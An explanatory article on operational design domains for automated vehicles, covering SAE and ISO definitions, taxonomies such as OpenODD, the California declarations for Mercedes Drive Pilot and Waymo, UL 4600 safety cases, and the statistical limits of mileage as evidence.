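# Operational design domains as limits on where and when automated vehicles may drive

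## What an operational design domain is and how it relates to distribution shift

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, including the roads, speeds, weather, traffic and hours of the day. A driverless car might detect water on a flooded stretch of road, slow down, and still drive in, even though its maker may well have excluded flooded roads from the ODD.

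Developers rely mainly on the operational design domain (ODD) to keep a learned system out of conditions they did not build or test it for. Much of the difficulty with ODDs arises because the limits are written down while the system learns from data, and the written limits may not match the conditions the training data covers.

### The definition and its history

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, gives the standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The April 2021 edition defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.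 One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daytime only. Another is a system that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A feature has a single ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only when all of those variables are within their limits.

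The first edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) used the "driving mode" instead of the ODD, and gave detailed definitions only for the three highest levels of automation. SAE's summary of that edition, *Automated driving*, describes a driving mode as a type of driving scenario with characteristic demands, such as merging onto an expressway or sitting in a slow traffic jam. In September 2016, SAE revised the document and reissued it as a recommended practice rather than an information report. ACT Research's *What is operational design domain* quotes wording from an unspecified edition that seems transitional, since it includes the ODD but lists only "driving modes" as part of it. By 2021 SAE was recommending against the term "driving mode" because it is imprecise and leaves out many of the conditions that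 make up an ODD. The 2021 revision, written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, as SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) explains.

The April 2021 edition has probably been replaced or soon will be. Nimonik, a reseller of standards, lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, as the current revision, but SAE International's own catalogue page for the April 2021 edition lists no successor. The British standards body BSI lists the technically equivalent ISO text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. Nimonik's listing does not show whether the definition of the ODD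 has changed in the new edition.

### Levels, fallback and the minimal risk condition

What happens at the edge of an ODD depends on who is driving. SAE calls the job of driving the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task excludes "strategic" decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

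At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, while a human driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, and SAE uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for these levels. SAE expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems, but not Level 2 systems, to monitor their own ODD limits and prevent operation outside them.

The fallback is the response to a failure or to the car leaving its ODD. At Level 3, a person performs the fallback. They may look away from the road but must take over when the system alerts them, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The car could pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on or stop in its lane, depending on what has failed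 and where it is.

Only Level 5 has no ODD limit, which SAE explains as the ability to drive anywhere in a region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. SAE lists flooded roads, white-out snowstorms and glare ice among the conditions that may defeat even a Level 5 system, which should then pull over and wait. The car in the flood therefore did something that SAE does not expect of an ADS at any level. According to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a survey of the levels in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, so every ADS on the road at that point had an ODD limit.

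### Distribution shift

The perception software in automated vehicles relies on neural networks that learn from example images, rather than on handwritten rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Training adjusts a network's parameters until it labels most of the training images correctly. Engineers then measure its error rate on other images. That rate applies on the road only if images from the road follow the same statistical distribution as the test images. Engineers call a difference between these distributions distribution shift, and they call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those represented in the development data.

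*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) formally defines covariate shift, one form of distribution shift, as a change in the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, while the relation between inputs and labels, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. Here *x* is an input, such as a camera image, and *y* is its correct label. The paper's example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. Pedestrians should still be labelled as pedestrians, but the images have brightness and contrast values that the model rarely saw in training.

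Distribution shift can have several causes. Rain or fog may be heavier than the designers anticipated. The training sample may be biased because some situations are too expensive or too dangerous to record. Faults in the car can also cause a shift, such as a camera that produces blurred images, a sensor mounting that has degraded and begun to vibrate, or a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Such faults can shift the network's inputs even when the road, weather and time of day all meet the ODD's requirements.

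### The world, the ODD and the learned model

Hodge and colleagues represent the ODD and the learned model as nested sets. The outermost set, W, contains everything the system could experience. C, the ODD, is the part of W for which the developer must provide safety assurance. M, the model's approximation of the ODD, lies inside C but does not fill it, because the data are insufficient or contain errors. M also has holes, labeled B, caused by faults in the model's structure or training.

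They illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may fall in C but outside M, because the model had too little to learn from. A sign may also fall in B because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and with those settings the model never learned that sign. In the last two cases the ODD offers no protection, because the car is operating inside it.

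The picture is simplified in two ways. Hodge and colleagues let C equal W at Level 5, but SAE exempts a Level 5 system from conditions that no ordinary driver could manage, so part of W lies outside C even at that level. Drawing M wholly inside C also leaves out conditions that the ODD excludes but the model would handle well. Such conditions are common; for example, the road next to the port truck's prescribed route may look just like the route.

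Treating the two boundaries as independent is therefore more useful, and gives four combinations. The geofence in the table is a map boundary that the software will not drive the vehicle across.

| | Resembles the development data | Does not resemble the development data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A dry, well-marked street at midday, on a route that the test fleet has driven many times | A rare traffic sign on an approved street in fair weather, with only a few examples in the training images |
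| Outside the ODD | A street just past the geofence, with the same layout and markings as the streets inside it | A road under floodwater, for a system whose ODD excludes flooding and whose training images hardly show it |

If the car refuses to drive on the street past the geofence, the passenger has to walk a short distance and safety does not improve, at least as far as perception goes. The flooded road is dangerous, but the developer has two chances to catch the problem, because the car could check for an excluded condition and could also respond to unusual input. The rare sign is harder to catch because every condition on the list holds, so no check of the ODD will trigger, and the network may return a wrong answer with high confidence. Only a monitor that examines the inputs themselves has a chance of detecting the problem.

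### Why written categories do not settle the matter

Even a carefully written ODD cannot guarantee that everything inside it resembles the training data, partly because people write ODDs in words and thresholds, while a network receives pixels and laser returns. "Light rain at dusk on an urban street" is one entry in the written description, but it covers an endless variety of images, with drops on the lens and brake lights reflecting off wet asphalt. A developer can have thousands of these images and still lack one that resembles a scene the vehicle will encounter.

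An ODD with ten attributes and five permitted values for each would allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. Most of these will never occur in anyone's test drives, even though each individual value does.

A list of categories also leaves out how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why this matters with a toy classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94% on average. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the figure is 90.7%. In general the accuracy is a weighted sum,

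accuracy = Σ *p(c)* · *a(c)*,

where *a(c)* is the accuracy in category *c* and *p(c)* is the share of inputs that belong to it. An ODD of the usual kind fixes which categories *c* may occur and is silent on *p(c)*. Wiesbrock, who works on obstacle detection for trains, concludes that tests must be representative of the ODD as well as complete, and proposes adding probabilities to the description. For cars the consequence is uncomfortable. If a system copes less well with rain than with dry roads, a move from a dry city to a wet one will raise its error rate, without any change in the ODD or the software.

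Even a condition that the list names can have an unclear boundary. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its map and the vehicle ahead. When they later fade for longer, it prompts the human to take over. SAE does not necessarily count such temporary changes as an exit from the ODD, because the ADS determines when a change requires the fallback. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the software also determines whether it has reached its own limits.

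An ODD is still useful, because a smaller C is easier for M to fill, and with a small enough C the problem nearly disappears. SAE points out that driverless airport shuttles, which run on a fixed course behind physical barriers and are protected from the weather, have existed for decades. But a small C also makes a system less useful. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), Level 3 systems on German motorways worked only in good weather, on approved stretches and at up to 60 km/h until their maximum speed was recently raised. They cost €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched themselves off. BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two of its models.

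### Declared, operated and handled

People use the term ODD for several distinct things. One goal of *ADS Standards Hot Topics*, a TRB standards workshop, was to clear up confusion between the ODD, usage and capabilities.

The *declared domain* is the ODD as a company states it to a regulator or the public. SAE lets the manufacturer determine the ODD, and acknowledges in a footnote that business considerations, such as revenue potential and risk management, may influence the choice. A declared domain is therefore a statement of intent. SAE explicitly treats automation levels the same way, since the manufacturer assigns them and no set of tests can conclusively verify them. A system designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 merely because it meets a road it cannot drive.

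The *scope of operation* is where, when and in what weather a company lets its vehicles drive at a given moment. It is normally narrower than the declared domain. For example, a company whose declared domain covers a whole city in all but the worst weather might keep its cars to half the districts and bring them in when a storm is approaching. Setting the scope is part of the strategic side of driving, which SAE separates from the driving task, and fleet operators can change the scope from day to day.

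Then there are the conditions that the system can *in fact handle*. No company can write this set down exactly, because tests, mileage and crashes give only partial evidence about it. It also differs from M in the nested picture because it depends on the whole system, not only its networks. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant, who advises the car from a distance without driving it, sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car handled the situation even though it could not identify the object. The car in the flood, by contrast, detected the water but responded badly.

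Ideally, the scope of operation lies inside the declared domain, and the declared domain lies inside what the system can handle. A company can largely enforce the first condition with a geofence and its control over dispatch. The second is an empirical claim that may be false. If the declared domain of the flooded car excluded flooded roads, the car left its ODD when it reached the water and should have performed a fallback. If the domain included them, the company had declared more than the system could handle. Either way, the company could have kept its cars off the road during the storm, a precaution that doesn't depend on the car's abilities.

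## How the conditions are written down

An ODD written as "downtown, in fair weather" is easy to understand but too vague to check. Two people may disagree about whether drizzle counts as fair weather, and a computer cannot apply the phrase. Since 2020, industry groups and standards bodies have published vocabularies and file formats that let developers state the same limits precisely. Companies still decide how precise to make their public declarations.

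### From route maps to taxonomies

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020), whose members then included Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit, published an early vocabulary for driverless fleets. It recommends that developers start from a map rather than from general classes of road, such as "minor arterials", because engineers apply those labels inconsistently and a label is therefore a poor guide to what a car will meet. Under this method, the developer picks actual routes and records what is on them, including tunnels, blind turns, school zones and low-lying stretches that tend to flood. The developer then tests the system there to find out what the car must avoid, and writes down which conditions are permitted and which are not.

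The lexicon attaches numbers to everyday words. Light rain is less than 0.25 cm per hour, moderate rain is up to 0.76 cm, and anything above that is heavy. Fog has a five-step scale, with visibility below 61 metres at the severe end. However, AVSC warns that a car may not measure any of these quantities. "Moderate rain" in an ODD can be a proxy for how much the rain obscures the sensors, and it gives passengers a rough idea of when the service will run. The 0.76 cm figure may therefore not be a threshold in the software.

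AVSC's worked example is a service in downtown Detroit that runs in daylight, at up to 35 mph, in lanes at least 12 feet wide and with a cellular connection. A table lists conditions explicitly inside the ODD, such as light rain, and conditions explicitly outside it, such as standing water. Moderate rain is in neither list, so the reader has to guess whether it is allowed. AVSC also describes the service in prose, where the wind limit is gusts of 35 mph, while the table gives a "strong breeze" of 31 mph. The lower figure may refer to steady wind, but AVSC does not explain the difference.

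In the same year BSI published PAS 1883, a taxonomy that arranges ODD attributes in a tree from general to specific. A PAS is a specification that BSI produces quickly to meet an immediate need, and it does not have the status of a British Standard. The content of PAS 1883 contributed to an international standard, and BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying that standard.

The international standard is ISO 34503, or ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). It divides an ODD into three branches:

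- *Scenery elements* are the things with a fixed location, such as zones, lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces. A bridge that opens for ships belongs here, because its state changes but its location does not.
- *Environmental conditions* are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity.
- *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself, so the car's own speed can be part of its ODD.

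### Attributes, ranges and conditional rules

Each branch divides into attributes, and each attribute takes either categories, such as types of road, or a range, such as millimetres of rain per hour. ISO lets developers choose the level of detail, but a developer who allows a general attribute also allows everything beneath it in the tree. For example, a developer who writes "rain" also allows cloudbursts. If the system can only handle light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, the ODD should specify that. Similarly, a zone in the ODD includes everything inside it except what the developer explicitly excludes.

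Some limits depend on others. In ISO's example, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in the rain. Rain and a speed of 60 km/h are each inside this ODD, but the two together are outside it. A limit can also include a duration. A developer might allow up to two minutes of heavy rain, presumably so that a brief shower does not end the trip.

ISO has separate terms for real-world conditions. The *target operational domain* is the set of real conditions where a company wants to deploy a system. The *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around the vehicle right now, and an ODD exit occurs when these no longer fit the ODD. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) argues that earlier definitions caused many misunderstandings because they used ambiguous terms and had no word for the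 operating conditions themselves.

ISO's account is still somewhat confusing. ISO first describes the target domain as often larger than the ODD, but shortly afterwards expects the ODD to be larger. Both cases can occur. A city with snowy winters has conditions outside the ODD of a car that cannot drive in snow, while a short shuttle route may cover much less than the ODD of a capable car. In the snowy city, but not on the shuttle route, the company must plan for conditions that it did not design the car for.

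### Conditions that nobody listed

The OpenODD standard makes this kind of description readable by software. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers, toolmakers and research institutes, released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Developers can write a description in YAML (a plain-text format of nested names and values), a spreadsheet, or a language already used for simulated driving scenarios, and can translate it between these formats. The intended uses include sorting a library of test scenarios into those inside and outside the ODD, and finding which scenarios a new version of the ODD has added.

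To do this, a program needs an answer for every attribute. In the concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive, but requires each ODD to be complete relative to the taxonomy it uses. Every attribute has to fall inside or outside, with no fuzzy boundary. Few people want to write out hundreds of entries, so a default can cover the ones they leave out. A *permissive* default allows everything the developer has not excluded, while a *restrictive* default excludes everything the developer has not allowed. Moderate rain in Detroit, for example, is inside the ODD under a permissive default and outside it under a restrictive one.

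The restrictive default is safer when someone forgets to list a condition. The trip is cancelled or interrupted, whereas under a permissive default the car drives in a condition that nobody considered. The drawback is that the service stops more often, sometimes unnecessarily.

But a restrictive default only covers attributes that are in the taxonomy. If it excluded everything unlisted, the car could never set off, because every street contains something the taxonomy lacks, such as the colour of a shopfront. If a taxonomy has no attribute for smoke, a restrictive ODD based on it does not exclude smoke. Neither default helps with conditions that nobody thought of when writing the taxonomy.

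### A small ODD and three situations

Here is an ODD for an imaginary taxi service in a port city. It uses ISO's three branches and a simplified notation similar to YAML. Distributor roads are the mid-sized roads that link main routes to local streets.

```
default: exclude whatever is not listed

scenery:
  zone: inner-city geofence
  road types: local roads, distributor roads
  speed limit: up to 50 km/h
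  road surface: dry, damp or wet, without standing water
  work zones: none

environment:
  rainfall: 0 to 7.6 mm/h
  snowfall: none
  visibility: at least 250 m
  light: daylight, or night with street lighting
  mobile network: connected

dynamic elements:
  other road users: cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles,
                    bicycles, pedestrians
  own speed:
    no rain: up to 50 km/h
    rain up to 2.5 mm/h: up to 40 km/h
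    rain above 2.5 mm/h: up to 30 km/h
```

At ten in the evening, a car is driving at 40 km/h on a lit distributor road in rain of 2 mm per hour. All of this is within its ODD. The rain then increases to 4 mm per hour, which the ODD allows only at speeds up to 30 km/h. The car is now outside its ODD until it slows down. It doesn't need to stop or call for help, because its speed is one of the conditions and it can change that.

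An hour after rain stops, visibility may be excellent while 20 centimetres of water remain in an underpass. The conditions then satisfy every weather entry, and only the entry for the road surface puts the underpass outside the ODD. A developer who thought of flooding only as heavy rain would have left that entry out. The developer could also add a conditional rule that closes the underpass for some hours after a storm, which would work even if the car cannot judge the depth of the water.

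In a funeral procession, a horse-drawn hearse leads a line of cars through a red light. Horses are not among the listed road users, so the restrictive default puts the scene outside the ODD, while a permissive default would include it. If the hearse is motorised instead, every vehicle is on the list and the scene is inside the ODD under either default, although the hard part, a line of cars that ignores the traffic light, has not changed.

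The list does not cover the funeral because an ODD describes what may be present and mostly leaves out how it behaves. ISO uses a separate term, *scenario*, for a description that includes behaviour. A tester takes part of the ODD, adds road users and their actions, and checks how the car responds. There is no obvious limit to the number of scenarios possible under even one combination of conditions.

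### How long a full list would be

The conditions alone are already numerous. An ODD with 12 attributes, each with four possible values, has

4¹² = 16,777,216

combinations. If a developer simulated each of them for one minute, one after another, it would take nearly 32 years. A thirteenth attribute would multiply the number by four. Shrinking the ODD has an equally large effect in the other direction: with three values per attribute instead of four, 3¹² = 531,441 combinations remain, about 3% of the original number. This is a strong practical argument for a narrow ODD.

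Testers can run fewer tests by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Twelve attributes with four values each form 66 pairs of attributes, and each pair can take 16 combinations of values, which makes 1,056 pairings. One test covers 66 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Such tests may still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet road and faded lane markings.

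Twelve attributes is also a small number. In the Volkswagen-led study *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) extended a subset of ISO's taxonomy with concepts from their own development work. The result had 232 concepts, including 55 kinds of road marking and 27 kinds of sign, but no pedestrians, vehicles or anything else that moves. If each concept could be either present or absent, there would be 2²³², or about 7 × 10⁶⁹, combinations. Many are impossible, since a road can't be both unmarked and freshly marked, but any plausible pruning would still leave too many to test.

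Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, argue that a developer needs to list not only the conditions the car may drive in, but also the objects and events it must detect and respond to, the manoeuvres it must perform, and the faults it must manage. Their objects include street dining, parades, farm animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft. Their events include civilians directing traffic, a passenger in distress, an attempted carjacking, and people reserving parking spaces with chairs.

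The authors compiled these lists from factors they had found relevant, and they expect any such list to be incomplete. They offer theirs as the start of a public master list, so that developers at least stop missing problems that are already known. The lists do not rank entries by frequency or danger, which limits their use for deciding what to test first. Still, rarity is a weak reason to leave something out. If an ordinary driver meets a funeral procession once in ten years, a fleet of 3,650 cars that each drive as much as that person will meet about one a day.

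Koopman's main conclusion is that geofencing alone cannot make validation tractable. A developer can keep a car away from a difficult junction, but the car may encounter a chair in the road or a carjacker on any street. Those events are therefore inside the ODD of any car that uses public roads, even if nobody has written them down.

### Two declarations in California

Published declarations are much shorter than any of these taxonomies. The narrowest in California is for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, and the broadest is for Waymo's driverless taxis. The California DMV (2026), the state's motor vehicle department, keeps a list of companies that may deploy automated vehicles, with a summary of each ODD. The list still included Drive Pilot as of 5 November 2026. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, filed with the California Public Utilities Commission,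 sets out an ODD that the DMV had last approved in November 2025.

| | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways and highways in four metropolitan areas, plus Interstate 5 and Interstate 15 towards Nevada | All roadway types within a mapped area, including freeways, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | Up to 40 mph | All speed limits |
| Time | Daytime | All times of day and night |
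| Weather | "Sufficient" weather, excluding flooded highways, heavy smoke, dust or fog, and snowstorms | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |

The Mercedes-Benz entry is restrictive about roads and hours but closer to permissive about weather, with a list of exclusions and the word "sufficient" to cover the rest. It also differs from the California DMV's (2023) announcement of the permit, which excluded construction zones, heavy rain and any weather "determined to impact performance" of the system. The current summary includes neither construction zones nor heavy rain among its exclusions. The exclusion for weather that affects performance is circular, because drivers would need to know what the system can handle to know where its ODD ends.

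Drive Pilot is still on the permit list, but Mercedes-Benz left it out of the updated S-Class, its flagship, in early 2026, Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Owners had paid $2,500 a year for a system that worked only on certain highways, in clear daylight and in slow traffic. Later that year, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that it had introduced Level 3 too early, according to Perez in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. A successor that works at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather is in development but has no release date, the Czech motoring site Auto.cz reports in *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

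Waymo's statement has only two exclusions. The ODD leaves out everywhere outside the mapped area, and Waymo "will not at this time" allow driverless operation when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". Falling snow is therefore within the ODD as long as it doesn't settle. The statement gives no figure for "widespread", so it is unclear whether a single icy bridge would count. The snow and ice exclusion applies to driverless operation, so it may not rule out driving on snow with a trained driver in the car. Waymo lists no exclusion for flooded roads, smoke, construction zones or emergency scenes.

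Summaries can make a broad declaration broader. The California DMV's permit table from March 2025 (California DMV, 2025) listed "All rain, fog, and other conditions" for Waymo and omitted the exception for snow and ice. Yet Waymo says its weather terms have not changed since the application that the DMV approved that month.

Waymo does not defend its broad ODD at length, but its statement suggests how it could. The system adapts to conditions, for example by slowing down as fog thickens or rain increases. Waymo also reports that its technology has proved "highly transferable" to new places, though it still validates the system before starting driverless service in a new area. It can also restrict its cars at any time by area, hour, road feature or weather, using what it calls dynamic operating parameters. A broad ODD has a commercial advantage too, since Drive Pilot's limits, though easy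 to describe, made it hard to sell.

The first two reasons are claims about what the system can handle, and the statement offers no evidence for them. The third puts the working limits in the scope of operation instead of the declared domain. Waymo says its cars can reach a minimal risk condition when they meet conditions outside the "applicable operating parameters", so the limits that matter during a trip may be much tighter than the declared ones. But Waymo does not list those parameters in the statement, and it can change them from one hour to the next. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the statement how much rain would take the cars off the road, whereas they can check whether Drive Pilot switches off above 40 mph.

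The breadth of Waymo's ODD benefits the public in one way, by leaving the company fewer excuses. If Drive Pilot drove onto a flooded highway, Mercedes-Benz could reply that the system's ODD excludes flooded highways, and the dispute would then be about why the system had not handed over to the driver. Waymo would find it hard to argue that a flooded street inside its map was outside its ODD.

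## How a safety case justifies the limits

The imaginary taxi company in the port city allows its cars to drive in rain of up to 7.6 mm per hour. To justify that figure, it would have to show that the cars drive acceptably well in such rain and that they respond acceptably when the rain gets heavier. Developers set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The main standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles is UL 4600, from the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

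### Claims, arguments and evidence

UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. The current, third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), dated 17 March 2023. It added driverless trucks to the scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

UL lets developers choose their own sensors, software and design process. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case". A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the company that developed the standard with UL, explain these as answers to the questions "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?", respectively.

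In an example from Koopman (2021), the claim is that the system avoids pedestrians, and the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. This argument is broken into smaller claims that the system detects pedestrians, steers around those it detects, and stops if it cannot steer around them. Tests, simulations or analysis must support each claim.

For the port-city taxis, the company might claim that the sensors can detect pedestrians in rain of 7.6 mm per hour, that a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop within the distance it can see, and that the car detects when rain exceeds the limit. The last claim may be the hardest to support if, as AVSC warned, the car does not measure rainfall. Writing out the argument exposes this gap, which is easy to miss when reading only the ODD.

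UL 4600 consists mainly of numbered clauses, each with a list of "prompt elements" that the developer must consider. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL grades these as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and marks others as pitfalls. Koopman describes them as "Did you think of that?" lists. The items include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. The developer must argue that the risk is acceptable despite each item, but does not have to build a defence against every one.

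The clauses specify the topics a developer must address in more detail than the results the car must achieve. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the draft that UL's committee voted on. A developer who claims that the car's perception performs acceptably must report at least the rates of false negatives, which are objects the system missed, and false positives, which are objects it detected that were not there. The developer must also argue that these rates are low enough. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. UL also describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 by addressing the required topics in a well-formed argument,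 without its cars having to pass a driving test.

### What the developer must show about the ODD

A safety case covers a given environment, so the ODD determines how much the developer has to prove. UL does not let developers assume that this environment is orderly. If a car needs lane markings, for example, the developer must specifically rule out operation without them. UL (2023) gives the examples of a car parking in a farm field among cows and hay bales, and a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire. As with the permissive default described earlier, any condition the developer fails to exclude remains in the case. Here, however, this makes the safety case longer instead of letting the car drive in more conditions.

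Showing that an ODD is complete enough is harder. Developers can show that they looked carefully for relevant conditions, but not that they found all of them. *Setting AI in context* (2022) points out that SAE's definition leaves open how a developer should argue for completeness. UL's prompt lists help, but UL calls them non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) recommends that the description also include how often the developer expects each condition and which rare elements are in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

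UL's most useful rule about ODDs is that a developer who excludes a condition must argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. If the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings, a geofence and good maps will keep the car away from most of them. But a road crew may remove the markings from an ordinary street and leave it open to traffic, so the developer must also argue that the company will identify such streets quickly.

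UL's other example is unforecast snow during a trip. The developer argues that the car can stop safely in its lane despite the snow, and presents evidence that snow is rare enough there that occasional stops add only an acceptable amount of risk. That evidence depends on the local climate, so the company cannot reuse it in a snowier city, even with identical cars and software. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes separate approvals for the vehicle and for its deployment in a particular environment, which would catch this kind of problem.

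Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that a safety case must include detecting and responding to an ODD exit. Engineers in other fields have often left this to a human operator, such as a pilot who is supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has no operator on board, so the developer must show that the system avoids trips outside its ODD and responds safely enough when an unforeseen event forces it out at short notice. Fratrik and Nneji include ODD violations among the abnormal conditions that a safety case under UL 4600 covers.

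UL requires developers to consider how the environment, the types of object on the road, and people's behavior may change after release. Developers track such changes with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If the taxi company assumed that heavy rain would interrupt no more than one trip in 10,000, it could count the interruptions, and a higher rate would show that the assumption had failed.

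*Lagging* indicators measure harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while *leading* indicators are meant to give a warning before anyone is hurt. One leading indicator in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) is the number of pedestrians that a single sensor channel fails to detect. Other sensors may still detect them, so the car doesn't hit them, but the safety margin is smaller than the developer thought. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL does not accept lagging indicators alone. They suggest several responses when an indicator crosses its threshold, including lowering speeds, tightening the geofence and grounding the fleet. A company can make any of these changes to its scope of operation immediately and decide later whether to revise the declared domain.

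### Hazards that nobody has found yet

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with crashes that happen when every part of the car works as designed. Koopman and Widen describe two sources of such crashes. The developer's requirements may be incomplete, or the technology may have limits, as when a radar pulse produces no return or a parked van hides a pedestrian. These flaws become dangerous when the car meets a *triggering condition*, such as low sun that hides a traffic light from the camera.

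Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Known scenarios that are not hazardous need little further work. Developers can deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or by excluding the triggering condition from the ODD, for example by keeping the car off a west-facing street in the last hour before sunset. The main difficulty is the unknown hazardous scenarios, which nobody can tell apart in advance from the unknown scenarios that are not hazardous. Developers search for them through testing and driving, and can deal with them once they are found.

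An ODD cannot specifically exclude unknown hazards, but a narrower ODD tends to contain fewer of them because the car encounters fewer kinds of road and weather.

Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 21448 relies on the assumption that a developer can make the specification complete enough before deployment to remove unreasonable risk. The indicators in UL 4600 are partly there in case this assumption is wrong. Selva Kumar (2024) builds on them in a framework for finding unknown hazardous scenarios as ODDs expand. Rabe (2026) adds that ISO 21448 still lacks explicit support for managing datasets, including training data.

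ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification specifically for automated driving systems. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) describe it as a guide to design, verification and validation, with risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring after deployment. It also calls for a safety case, which must show acceptable safety for specific features and environments. Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using it with UL 4600, which provides the structure of the overall argument. UL does not require developers to use any particular ISO standard.

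### What mileage can prove about one condition

A long record of driving without serious crashes is usually the most persuasive evidence for a safety case. Such a record can be strong evidence of how safely a fleet drives overall, but it provides very little evidence of how the fleet handles a rare condition within the ODD.

Suppose that serious crashes occur independently of each other, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then

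P(no crashes) = e^(−λn).

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the upper bound with 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a serious crash, its serious crash rate is at most one per 33 million miles, with 95% confidence. But if only 0.1% of those miles were in heavy rain, there are only 100,000 miles of evidence for that condition, and the upper bound on the rate in heavy rain is one per 33,000 miles, a thousand times weaker.

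The record doesn't show that heavy rain is dangerous for this fleet, but it would probably look much the same if rain were a serious problem. A system that crashed on average once per 100,000 miles of heavy rain would still have a 37% chance of driving that distance without a crash. To get the same bound for heavy rain as for driving overall, the fleet would need to drive 100 million miles in heavy rain, which would take 100 billion miles in total with the same mix of weather.

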